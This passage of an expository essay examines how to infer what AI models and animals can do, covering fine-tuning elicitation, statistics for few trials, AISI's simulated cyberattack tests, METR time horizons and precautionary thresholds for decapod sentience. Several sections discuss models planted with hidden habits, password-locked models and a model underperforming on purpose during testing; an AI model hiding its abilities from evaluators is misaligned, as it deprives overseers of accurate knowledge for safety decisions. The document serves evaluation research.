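
Model A's jump after five examples is the clearest sign that it could already read Roman numerals. Five numerals can hardly teach a model the system, and may not include all seven letters, but they can show it that the tester wants a number. Donoway and colleagues make the same point with the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A model that can give any of these answers may need only one example to learn which kind the tester wants.

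If a model improves on material it wasn't trained on, it did more than memorise its examples. How strongly the gain suggests earlier knowledge depends on the task. Learning a hundred Welsh words doesn't teach a model the next hundred, so a large gain on new words would be strong evidence. A gain on new Roman numerals is weaker evidence, because a model can learn the rule from examples and apply it to new cases, as Model B did when its score rose to 38%.

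Model B's gain of 34 points therefore shows how much a model can learn from the hundred examples. Model A gained 89 points. The two models had the same training apart from the numerals, so a general skill at learning from examples can't explain the difference. If both models had reached 93%, the tester would have had no reason to think that model A already had the ability. That might have happened with 10,000 examples, because both models could then have learned the system thoroughly. It is therefore best to compare the models early in training as well as at the end.

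### Measuring how much the examples taught

Counting examples is a crude measure, because one example can contain much more information than another. Donoway and colleagues count bits instead. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of *p*, that answer contains log₂(1/*p*) bits of information. A probability of one half gives 1 bit. A probability of 1 in 4,096 gives 12 bits, and is about the chance of blindly guessing the right number from the 3,999 that Roman numerals normally cover.

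The *excess description length* measures how much a model learned from its training examples that also helps it with new problems. It is the sum, over all the examples, of the model's loss on each answer just before training on it minus the finished model's average loss on a new answer.

Suppose that encoding each of the first five answers takes 12 bits with model A, and each of the other 95 takes 0.5 bits, the same as a new answer at the end of training. The total above that final level is 5 × (12 − 0.5), or 57.5 bits. With model B, the hundred answers take 10 bits each on average, and a new answer still takes 6 bits at the end of training, so the total is 100 × (10 − 6), or 400 bits. Model A gained 89 points from 57.5 bits, while model B gained 34 points from 400 bits.

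Real models show a similar contrast. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper that uses the same measure, found that drawing out an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance. Donoway and colleagues also tested directly whether earlier knowledge explains the difference. When they first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, the information needed for the new task fell by a factor of about 10 to 100.

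The measure has weaknesses. A model can quickly learn how to lay out its answers even if it lacks the ability to do the task, and this early gain may look like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the answer, not the words around it. The total also depends on the training method and doesn't show how the model arrives at its answers.

Other researchers have measured how much of a model has to change to bring out a latent ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from 2025, found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took between a few thousand and tens of thousands of parameters. A hundred parameters can store little of a new skill, so the model probably already had most of what it needed.

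### Controls in real experiments

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used matched controls like model B, though it tested for hidden behaviours instead of abilities. The researchers built five models, each with one bad habit, such as flattery or laziness, that appeared only in narrow circumstances. They trained each model and its control on the same 450 examples of the habit. In one version, this training changed only 5% of the parameters. All five models then showed their habit more strongly than their controls did. These were toy models, and to get such a control for a large commercial model, a developer would usually have to train a second large model.

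An untrained network is an easier control to set up. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, adapted the model Olmo3-7B to school mathematics problems. Their best score was 67.6% when they started from the model after *pretraining*, its initial training on a huge body of text, and 1.1% when they started from random parameters. Pretraining clearly supplied something essential, but the comparison doesn't show that it supplied the mathematics in particular, because a random network can't read English either.

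The same researchers measured the size of everything needed to adapt a model, including the code and any compressed prompts or training examples. With about 545 bytes, they raised a larger model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2% on the mathematics problems. Before adaptation, none of their pretrained models had scored above 30%. Raising the score another six points took about 150 kilobytes, roughly 275 times as much. They may have missed smaller adaptations, but the figures suggest that a gain in score can come partly from abilities the model already had and partly from what the adaptation taught it.

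Training can also partly elicit and partly teach a single fact, a bit like reminding someone of a half-forgotten name. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) trained a model to match medical terms with their identifier codes. The model learned the codes it already half knew more accurately than the rest, and the better it knew them, the sooner it learned them.

### Can fine-tuning add anything new?

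Some researchers think that training on a small sample rarely teaches a model to reason. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that such training only gets the model to write out reasoning it could already do, and that pretraining limits what any later training can achieve. Results with very few examples support the claim about small samples, but the claim about all later training is much stronger. Someone who accepted it could treat every successful fine-tuning as proof that the model already had the ability, which invites the complaint Brooks made about universal grammar.

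Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, suggest asking what the model could practically produce before the training. If it sometimes succeeds when given many attempts, training that makes those successes common is elicitation, even if the score rises sharply. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and more than 99% in 500. This test requires no training, but it doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, where blind guessing also succeeds eventually.

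Repeated sampling can miss abilities that depend on a long series of steps. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right one time in ten, it will get all ten right about once in ten billion attempts. A system that saves partial progress could find the solution much sooner. Li and Liu count this as creating a capability, because the system has changed what the model can reach. Someone more interested in the individual steps could say that the model could already do each one and lacked only a way to save its progress.

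Li and Liu treat training on examples and training with rewards alike, but examples from a stronger model or a search program can contain solutions that the original model would never have produced. Training on them can teach the model something new, while rewards may only make its existing answers more frequent. A report that fine-tuning raised a score should therefore state where the training examples came from.

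### When fine-tuning fails too

Suppose a third model trains on the hundred numerals and stays at 4%. It may be unable to read them, or the training may have gone wrong. For instance, if every numeral in the training set was below fifty, the examples contained no C, D or M, so they didn't show the model how to read test numerals with those letters.

A tester can check the procedure by putting a password lock on a model known to read Roman numerals and fine-tuning it in the same way. If the locked model recovers the ability and the third model does not, faulty training is a less likely explanation for the third model's failure. Repeating the training and trying another method would also help, because the results of full fine-tuning varied a lot with only a few examples.

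The tester should also check the model's scores during training. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied models that connect images with words. On material held back from training, one measure of their ability started at about 13.9 and rose to peaks between 15.6 and 17.7 during one kind of fine-tuning, but the gain didn't last. Someone who tested only the finished models could have concluded that they had never improved.

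If the procedure works on the locked model and the third model still fails after several attempts, the tester can conclude that this amount and kind of training does not bring out the ability. Li and Liu stress that more data or stronger pretraining might supply an ability that is out of reach for one model, budget and training process. The result therefore gives some reassurance that someone with only a hundred examples and the same methods could not bring out the ability, but much less reassurance about someone with ten thousand.

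## Stating a conclusion no stronger than the evidence

When an AI model completes a task without taking a shortcut, we learn that it can do at least that much. A failure doesn't show that the task is beyond the model, because a better prompt, harness or course of training might have led to success. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore argues that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound.

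In a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new harness, and the model exploited 71% of them with one attempt at each and all of them with several. The original 5% was a sound lower bound on what the model could do, but badly wrong as an upper bound.

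One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do a task, because the claim is only that it succeeds under some favourable conditions. No number of failures proves that it cannot, because it would have to fail under all such conditions, and nobody can test them all. The reverse holds for claims about reliability, where a single failure refutes "it always succeeds" and no number of successes proves it.

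Barnett and Thiergart write that a success "conclusively establishes" an ability. That claim is too strong unless someone has ruled out luck and the kind of cue that Clever Hans used. A lower bound on ability also applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. As they point out, a model that answers 60% of the questions on a standard cybersecurity test should do about as well on other questions from the same set, but real attacks don't come from that set.

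### Three successes in ten attempts

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives results from April 2026 for a model made by Anthropic. In a simulation called "The Last Ones", the model had to take over a company's network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, completing all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt.

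The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, or 30%, but its true success rate, the share of attempts that would succeed in a very long series, could easily be higher or lower. A plausible lower limit is the true rate at which three or more successes in ten would happen only one time in twenty, which is about 8.7%. At that rate, the chance is 40% for no successes, 38% for one and 16% for two, which leaves about 5% for three or more (figures are rounded).

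Statisticians call this the one-sided 95% *lower confidence limit*. Limits calculated this way exceed the true rate in no more than one experiment in twenty. The two-sided 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

A low success rate may matter little to someone who can keep trying. If the true rate is 30%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Even at 9%, it is about 60%.

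Suppose instead that Mythos Preview had failed all ten times. A model with a true success rate of 26% would do that about one time in twenty, so rates up to about 26% would remain possible. A model with a 10% success rate would do it 35% of the time. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, AISI would need about 300 attempts without a success.

The usual formula for error bars works badly with so few attempts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that it gives a margin of error of zero when a model fails every time or succeeds every time. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in the paper's simulations. The 9% and 26% above come from an exact method, which Bowyer and colleagues consider overly cautious. The two methods they prefer give a lower limit of about 13% for three successes in ten.

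### What the ten attempts do not cover

All these limits assume that the attempts were independent, with the same chance of success each time. If a wrong setting in the harness caused all ten attempts to fail, the ten failures would provide little more evidence than one. Bowyer and colleagues describe a similar problem with reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. A model that has trouble with a passage will tend to miss several of its questions, so error bars calculated as if the questions were independent are too narrow.

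The limits also apply only to the test conditions. Mythos Preview started with access to the network, and AISI allowed it 100 million tokens per attempt. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. A defended network would probably be harder, and failed attempts might alert the defenders, so the 97% is a poor guide to real attacks. However, the model was still making progress near the token limit, so AISI expects that a larger budget would improve its results.

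We can also infer little about other networks from ten attempts on one. Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focused on the technology that controls industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came before that technology, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking it.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. The newer version's success doesn't show that the earlier one could have completed "Cooling Tower" too, but the claim "Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" would have needed to specify the version. The rise from three to six completions of "The Last Ones" is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because two versions with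 the same true success rate would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour more than one time in ten.

### "Can" and "reliably does"

There may be a large gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, meaning it would succeed half the time on tasks of that length. Its 80% time horizon was only 27 minutes.

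METR gets both numbers from a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. Such a curve through the two points, with length on a logarithmic scale, gives about a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task and 43% on an eight-hour task. So Opus 4.5 can do some tasks that take a person a full working day, but it can't be relied on to do every task that takes an hour.

Neither horizon is precise. In a post on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The researcher who wrote the post helped develop the method and has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval of 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks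 and estimated how long the others would take.

Another weakness of the 80% horizon is that the 27 minutes partly reflects results on much longer tasks. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so METR cannot fit its top and bottom separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the whole curve may flatten, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model does no worse on short tasks.

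Higher levels of reliability are even harder to measure. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure depends more on the shape of the curve than on the model's ability. METR estimates that a real measurement would take about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths. This fits the arithmetic for repeated attempts, since a model needs 299 successes in a row to show a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. The measurement would also require far fewer than 1% of the tasks to be faulty. If 2% of them were impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

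A model that succeeds 50% of the time on average might have an even chance on every task, or it might always succeed on half of them and never on the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes something in between for OpenAI's GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

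How much repeated attempts help depends on whether a model has an even chance on every task or cannot do some of them at all. A model with an even chance on a task would almost always succeed at least once in ten attempts. If a third of the tasks are out of reach, it can never complete more than about two-thirds of them, however many attempts it gets. But METR runs each task about six times, and six failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 39%, so some of the tasks that GPT-5 always failed may have been within its reach.

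### Finding out which demands defeat the subject

To predict which tasks a model will fail, we need to know what made the earlier ones hard. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, points out that a system that scores 80% on a test is probably better than one that scores 50%, but that neither is any good if the questions were trivial. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, make the same point with the high jump. We can predict that an athlete who can clear any bar up to two metres will fail at three, but we can predict very little from knowing only that she has cleared 85% of her attempts, because we don't know how high the bars were.

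*Measurement layouts* apply this idea to abilities that nobody can measure directly. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues developed them in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. The researchers describe each task by its demands, such as how far away or how small a reward is, and infer the subject's abilities from the demands it fails to meet.

One method calculates the chance of success by subtracting the level of a task's demand from the subject's level of the matching ability and converting the difference into a probability. This is close to 1 if the ability far exceeds the demand and close to 0 if it falls far short. When a task requires two abilities and neither can make up for a lack of the other, the method multiplies the two probabilities. A computer program then uses the subject's results to estimate the levels of ability that would make those results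 likely, with a margin of error for each. The same formula can predict how the subject will do on a new task.

In an invented example, three AI models answer questions about documents. Each question is about a short or long document and takes one or five steps of reasoning to answer.

| Length of document | Steps of reasoning | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
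| 10 pages | 5 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 200 pages | 1 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 200 pages | 5 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Each model gets 20 of the 40 questions right. Model A's results are what we would expect if it had a 95% chance of handling either amount of reasoning, a 95% chance with ten pages and a 10% chance with 200. Multiplying these gives about 90% for the short documents and just under 10% for the long ones. Model A fails mostly on long documents and model B on long chains of reasoning. Neither demand explains model C's failures, so the method would treat them as noise. Someone who wants to look up single facts in long reports should choose model B, which can't be inferred from the overall scores.

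Burden, Voudouris and colleagues found similar differences among 68 AI agents entered in a competition to find rewards in a simulated 3D world. An agent called Juohmaru succeeded in 54% of the tasks and did worse when the reward was small, far away or behind it. Another, sparklemotion, succeeded in 36%, but its failures were almost unrelated to these features. The researchers held back a fifth of the tasks and predicted the results. Their predictions were better than those based on each agent's overall success rate, at least for agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time.

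The method depends on a correct list of demands. Suppose all the 200-page documents in the example were scans and all the short ones were typed. Model A might handle long documents well but be unable to read scans. A tester who listed only length and reasoning would wrongly attribute its failures to length. To tell the two demands apart, the tester would need to add scans to the list and also test the model on some short scans and some long typed documents.

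The researchers made a mistake of this kind in a test of their own method. One team invented 30 agents with known abilities, and a second team, which had not seen the abilities, tried to work them out from the agents' simulated results on tests of object permanence. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. One agent it got wrong had object permanence only in tasks with cups, which happened to be the only tests of object permanence without platforms. The second team's layout did not include the type of task, so the team wrongly concluded that this agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms.

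The second team also failed to spot agents that lacked object permanence but did well by going to where they had last seen the reward. If a layout doesn't include a shortcut as a possible explanation for success, researchers who rely on it will credit the subject with the ability, so a layout is no substitute for the controls that exposed Clever Hans.

Measurement layouts do not always predict well either. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) used them to explain the scores of agents in a contest. The layouts predicted new results about as well as linear regression, a much simpler method, and less well than XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method. For some agents, every method did worse than the baseline prediction. The contest's organisers showed ability profiles only for agents whose results the layout could predict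 reasonably well, which was sensible because a profile that cannot predict an agent's next result is a poor explanation of its earlier ones.

Listing the demands takes a lot of work. Prunty and colleagues use a language model to rate benchmark questions on 18 abilities, following rules written by experts. The ratings run from 0 for "not required" to 5 for a level that few adults would reach. The researchers could not rate every task in real jobs, so they asked 410 employees how important each ability was to their work. The results show which abilities matter most in a job, but not how much of each it requires. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the results to choose which systems to try out, not to replace trying them.

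### When a failure counts for more

A failure is better evidence of a limit when we know which demand caused it. An athlete who clears every bar up to 2 metres and misses at 2.10 has probably come close to her limit. If she had also missed at 1.50, the cause might be something else, such as a sore ankle. In AI models, as in animals, errors that increase with one demand are a sign of a real limit. The tester also needs tasks hard enough for the model to fail. The newer Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's main set every time, so testers could not find the limit of its ability with those tasks.

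Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers can, in principle, judge whether people could misuse a current model, provided the testers are better than any likely attacker at eliciting dangerous work from it. For instance, testers might have a version without safety training, or be able to fine-tune the model when attackers cannot. If testers still fail, attackers should fail too. But testers lose this advantage if someone steals the model, and they are more likely to outdo an amateur than a well-resourced government.

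The same reasoning does not work for a model that acts on its own. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such a model might use abilities its testers failed to bring out, or might have underperformed on purpose. Fine-tuning can help only if people can supply examples of the task, which they can't do for an attack that no human has thought of.

They conclude that behavioural tests cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. This is right if an upper bound means that nobody will ever get more out of the model. By their own account, tests could establish a narrower limit on what particular people can get out of it with particular tools, although they don't think current testing is good enough to do so.

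A safety margin allows for some of what testers missed. If the dangerous ability is taking over a whole network, developers can act as soon as a model manages something considerably easier. Several AI companies have policies that rely on such a margin. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the two abilities may be smaller than expected, or that both may appear together, since a better harness could improve both at once.

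"Cooling Tower" shows another way to misjudge a margin. When each step depends on the one before, a single obstacle prevents testers from seeing how a model would do on later steps. A model that stops at step 5 of 32 may be as close to success as one that stops at step 30, because it might find the remaining 27 steps easy. Testers can check this by starting some attempts beyond the obstacle.

### A scale of wordings

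The wording of a conclusion should match the evidence for it. The first three wordings below are for successes, and the others are for failures.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It did this once | One success, with a check for shortcuts and leaked answers |
| It succeeds at a rate of at least *p* under these conditions | Repeated independent attempts, a lower confidence limit and a list of the conditions |
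| It probably succeeds on related tasks | Successes on a varied sample of tasks, including new ones, that make the same demands |
| We have not shown that it can do this | Failures that an untested obstacle might explain |
| It is unlikely to succeed at this level of difficulty | Failures on many tasks at that level despite strong elicitation, successes on easier tasks with the same auxiliary demands, and more errors as the difficulty rises |
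| We rule it out for this purpose | Failures well below the level that matters, with more help than anyone in that situation would have, and a date for testing again |

AISI's ten attempts at "The Last Ones" support the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that the April version of Mythos Preview succeeds at least 9% of the time when it has 100 million tokens, access to the network and no defenders to contend with. AISI also makes the broader claim that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but one simulated network is not a varied sample. The model's 73% success rate on separate expert-level hacking challenges makes the broader claim more credible, though "probably capable" would fit the evidence better. For "Cooling Tower", the right conclusion in April was that the capability had not been shown.

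AISI is more careful about an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It estimates that, in its own set-up and with 2.5 million tokens per task, the model would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes and resemble those in its test. A reader who ignores any of these conditions will misunderstand the result. For instance, AISI acknowledges that the token limit leads it to underestimate what models can do, but it keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time.

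In animal research, Schweinfurth and Frommen recommend writing that an analysis "did not show a significant effect", rather than that there was no effect, and reporting the effect size or a confidence interval. They also warn against assuming that other individuals would fail in a different setting. Much of what researchers know about grey parrots' abilities with numbers and abstract ideas comes from one bird, Alex. His successes are evidence of what a grey parrot can do, but they don't establish how many others could do the same.

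"Ruled out" is the hardest wording to justify, but it can be justified for a narrow enough purpose. For example, an exam board might want to let students use a small translation model in a mathematics exam. Its testers give the model the best prompts they can find, fine-tune it on mathematics and allow it unlimited time. It passes a translation test in the same format, but fails all 300 problems in a varied set two years below the level of the exam. The testers can then be 95% confident that it would solve no more than about 1% of such problems, even with help that no student will have. The board can reasonably rule out the model as a way to cheat in this year's exam, as long as students cannot change the software. It would have to test next year's version before allowing it.

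## Choosing which error to risk

People often have to act before the evidence is complete, and even a well-worded conclusion doesn't settle what they should do. A government has to decide whether cooks may boil lobsters alive, and an AI company has to decide whether to release a model. Either could err by over-attribution or under-attribution. Since they can't be sure of avoiding both errors, they have to consider which would do more harm.

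### Two meanings of "conservative"

Scientists who call a conclusion conservative usually mean that they haven't credited the subject with an ability before the evidence establishes it. Morgan's canon recommends this caution. People whose job is to prevent harm may use the same word for the opposite policy of assuming the ability is present until tests rule it out.

The psychologist Nicola Clayton describes this tension in her foreword to *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, a 2021 report for the UK government by Birch, Burn and colleagues. Sentience is the capacity to have feelings, such as pain or pleasure. Clayton writes that researchers in comparative cognition concentrate on ruling out simpler explanations of behaviour, while those in animal welfare ask what an animal might be capable of experiencing.

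The same evidence can justify opposite precautions. Suppose tests suggest a 30% chance that an AI model can break into well-defended computer networks. Its developer would be wise to restrict access to it, while a bank considering replacing its human security testers with the model would be wise to keep them. The developer's main risk is underestimating the model, whereas the bank's is overestimating it.

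### A threshold based on the two costs

Let *p* be the probability that the ability is present. C_over is the cost of wrongly assuming it, and C_under is the cost of wrongly denying it. Acting as if the ability is present is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost, or average cost over many such decisions, is (1 − *p*) × C_over. Acting as if it is absent has an expected cost of *p* × C_under. The first is lower when:

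*p* > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If wrongly denying the ability is 19 times as bad as wrongly assuming it, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. If wrongly assuming it is four times as bad as wrongly denying it, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. A probability of 30% is above the first threshold and below the second, so the developer and the bank can both be right.

The cost of each error is how much more it costs than the right choice. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 million and would prevent £20 million of damage if a model were dangerous. Installing it needlessly wastes £1 million. Omitting it when the model is dangerous costs £19 million more than installing it would have. The threshold for installing it is therefore a 5% probability that the model is dangerous.

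The formula compares only two options, and a third may be better. Suppose a partial safeguard costs £100,000 and prevents half the damage. If there is a 3% chance that the model is dangerous, the expected cost is £600,000 with no safeguard, £1 million with the full one and £400,000 with the partial one. The partial safeguard has the lowest expected cost for any probability between 1% and 9%, so it can be worth using even when the risk is too small to justify the full one.

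### When the numbers are guesses

Nobody knows the probability that a lobster feels pain, or how much weight to give its pain if it does. Putting such guesses into a formula can make them look more precise than they are, and critics can fairly object to that. But a government has to decide whether to protect lobsters even if it refuses to estimate anything. If it waits until someone proves that they feel pain, it has in effect set its probability threshold for protecting them close to 100%.

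The exact numbers often don't change the decision. Suppose a group's estimates of the probability that the ability is present range from 10% to 40%, and its members think wrongly denying the ability would be 10 to 50 times as bad as wrongly assuming it. Their thresholds for taking precautions run from about 2% to 9%, so they should all take them. If one member thinks the two errors are equally bad, her threshold is 50%, so she would not take precautions, and the group's real disagreement is about how bad each error is. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, recommend checks of this kind to find out which disagreements affect what people should do.

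The threshold also determines how much evidence is enough. In *The value of Bayesian statistics for assessing credible evidence of animal sentience*, Seth and Dienes (2017) suggest adjusting the standard of evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how many times more likely the results are if the animal is sentient than if it isn't. Someone who starts with a 1% probability of sentience needs a Bayes factor of just over 5 to reach a threshold of 5%, but almost 400 to reach 80%.

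Guesses are most dangerous when the imagined harm is enormous. If wrongly denying sentience were a million times as bad as wrongly assuming it, a probability of about one in a million would be enough to assume sentience, and almost any animal would pass. A precautionary policy therefore needs a minimum standard of evidence. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2017), in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, rejects the idea of presuming every animal sentient until someone proves otherwise. Research could hardly ever overturn that presumption, and the law would have to cover the nematode worms and fruit flies used in laboratories. Stauffer (2017), in *Cautions about precautions*, agrees, calling the presumption "an extreme position".

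### Feeling and problem-solving are different abilities

Being good at solving problems is neither necessary nor sufficient for an animal to have feelings such as pain. Fischer and colleagues mention cats that could still learn simple associations after surgeons had disconnected the higher parts of their brains. Most researchers think such animals are not conscious, so simple learning is weak evidence of feeling.

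Behaviour can be good evidence of problem-solving, because solving a problem is something an animal does, but it is only indirect evidence of feeling. Even if we knew everything a crab could do, we might still disagree about whether it felt anything. Elwood himself accepts that there is no conclusive proof of pain in any animal.

### Should the law protect crabs and lobsters?

Crabs, lobsters, crayfish, prawns and shrimps belong to an order called the *decapods*. There is also evidence that decapods other than hermit crabs do more than withdraw from harm. Elwood's team brushed acetic acid or sodium hydroxide onto one antenna of each glass prawn. The prawns groomed that antenna more than the other and rubbed it against the side of the tank, but did so less if the team had first applied a local anaesthetic. Another team tried hydrochloric acid on three species of prawn and saw no such behaviour.

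In another experiment, shore crabs could enter either of two dark shelters and received shocks in one of them. After two trials, they began to favour the safe one. When crabs experienced the shelters one at a time, they didn't later prefer the safe one, although they had learned to leave the one where they were shocked more quickly.

Birch proposed in 2017 that one credible sign of sentience in one species should be enough to bring its whole order under animal protection law. There are about 15,000 species of decapod, so testing each before protecting it would delay action almost indefinitely. He still wanted experiments to meet normal scientific standards, and applied this lower standard of evidence only to legal decisions based on their results. Under this rule, the hermit crabs' response to shocks was enough to justify protecting all decapods.

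A single sign is a weak basis for a law. In 2005 a European Union panel recommended protecting decapods used in research, mainly because morphine seemed to reduce crabs' reactions to harm. Barr and Elwood later found that morphine made crabs unresponsive to everything. By then, the EU had dropped the recommendation because biomedical researchers opposed it. In *Refining the precautionary framework* (2017), Birch accepted that a single sign might sometimes call for urgent investigation instead of immediate protection.

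The 2021 report used eight criteria. Four concerned the nervous system, including whether the animal has receptors for harmful stimuli and whether painkillers affect its responses. The other four concerned behaviour, such as protecting wounds or weighing harm against reward. Birch and colleagues had high or very high confidence that true crabs met five of the criteria, which they called strong evidence of sentience. They had the same confidence that lobsters and crayfish met three, which they called substantial evidence. They had only medium confidence that hermit crabs and their relatives weigh harm against reward, the behaviour Birch had relied on in 2017.

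Penaeid shrimps, which scientists have barely studied, met only one criterion with high confidence. Birch and colleagues still recommended protecting all decapods. They pointed out that the gaps came from missing research rather than failed tests, and that the law already protects all vertebrates based on evidence from a few well-studied species. This is a reasonable argument for protecting shrimps, but it adds nothing to the evidence that shrimps feel pain.

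The UK adopted the recommendation through the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which became law that April (*Explanatory Notes*, 2022). The section headed *Supplementary and general* counts "any decapod crustacean" as an animal. The Act also created the Animal Sentience Committee, which examines whether the government has properly considered how new policies affect animals' welfare (UFAW, *The UK has recognised Animal Sentience in Law*, 2022).

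In *UK's animal welfare law not expected to have impact on shellfish restaurant industry*, the trade publication SeafoodSource expected the law to change little for restaurants. Considering animals when making policy is a small burden, so even a modest probability of sentience can justify it. Banning a way of killing them is a larger burden and needs a further argument. Birch and colleagues recommended banning the boiling of live decapods where a more humane method is available, unless an effective electric stun comes first, an exception that reduces the harm of being wrong.

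Some of these practical questions remain open. In July 2026, UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* published a letter from the Animal Law Foundation asking the Welsh Government for urgent guidance on killing crabs and lobsters. The Animal Sentience Committee warned in *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of 'animals'* that other welfare laws leave out some sentient animals.

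### What the critics get right

In *Reasons to Be Skeptical about Sentience and Pain in Fishes and Aquatic Invertebrates*, Diggles, Arlinghaus and colleagues (2024) argue that welfare regulation requires scientifically validated criteria, and that scepticism about claims of pain is therefore sound. They have a point about the evidence, because nobody can check the eight criteria against an independent measure of a crab's feelings. But this doesn't show that the law should wait, because waiting could allow a great deal of suffering if the sceptics are wrong.

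Elwood replies that if we can neither prove nor disprove that decapods feel pain, we must accept that it is possible and take precautions. On its own, this argument would also cover nematode worms, so he needs his further point that the experimental evidence makes pain in decapods more likely.

Other critics have focused on the drawbacks of protection. When the European Union considered protecting decapods in laboratories, representatives of British bioscience said it would add paperwork without improving welfare and make it harder for European research to compete. They also pointed out that scientists sometimes replace fish with crustaceans in experiments, and that regulating crustaceans would remove an incentive to do so. Birch took this last objection most seriously. He answered that the law could protect decapods while requiring less paperwork to use them than to use fish. That would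 work if lawmakers did it. Otherwise, any additional harm to fish should count against protecting decapods.

Fischer and colleagues defend a threshold of five criteria out of eight by comparing it with a past decision. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to birds, except those used in research or farming. By the researchers' count, birds would have met only three of the criteria on the evidence available in 1969, while flies and cockroaches now meet six. The researchers argue that anyone who approves of the 1970 decision to protect birds should accept precautions for animals for which the evidence is now stronger.

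Fischer and colleagues argue that it was much more reasonable in 1970 than it is now to think of birds as automata, in reply to the objection that birds seemed likely to be sentient anyway. But our approval of the decision may come partly from hindsight, since later research supported it. The law also left out farms and laboratories, which made it much less costly, so it is a better precedent for cheap precautions than for expensive ones.

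### Dangerous abilities in AI models

When an AI model might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks, wrongly concluding that it cannot is usually the more harmful error. AI companies therefore set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest level on its scale for cyber capabilities. On 1 September it placed the model at that level.

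Finding that an ability cannot be ruled out is a weak result, but it can justify a strong precaution. Barnett and Thiergart write that safeguards must at least protect against the abilities testers have seen. Those abilities are only a lower bound, so safeguards need to go further, though nobody can be certain how far.

The burden of proof also affects how carefully companies test. If they have to act only on abilities that tests have demonstrated, a company that tests badly will find less and face fewer restrictions. If they have to act on any ability they can't rule out, poor testing leads to more restrictions, so they have a reason to test well. But testing can't reduce the probability of a hidden ability to zero, so the second policy must also state how low is low enough.

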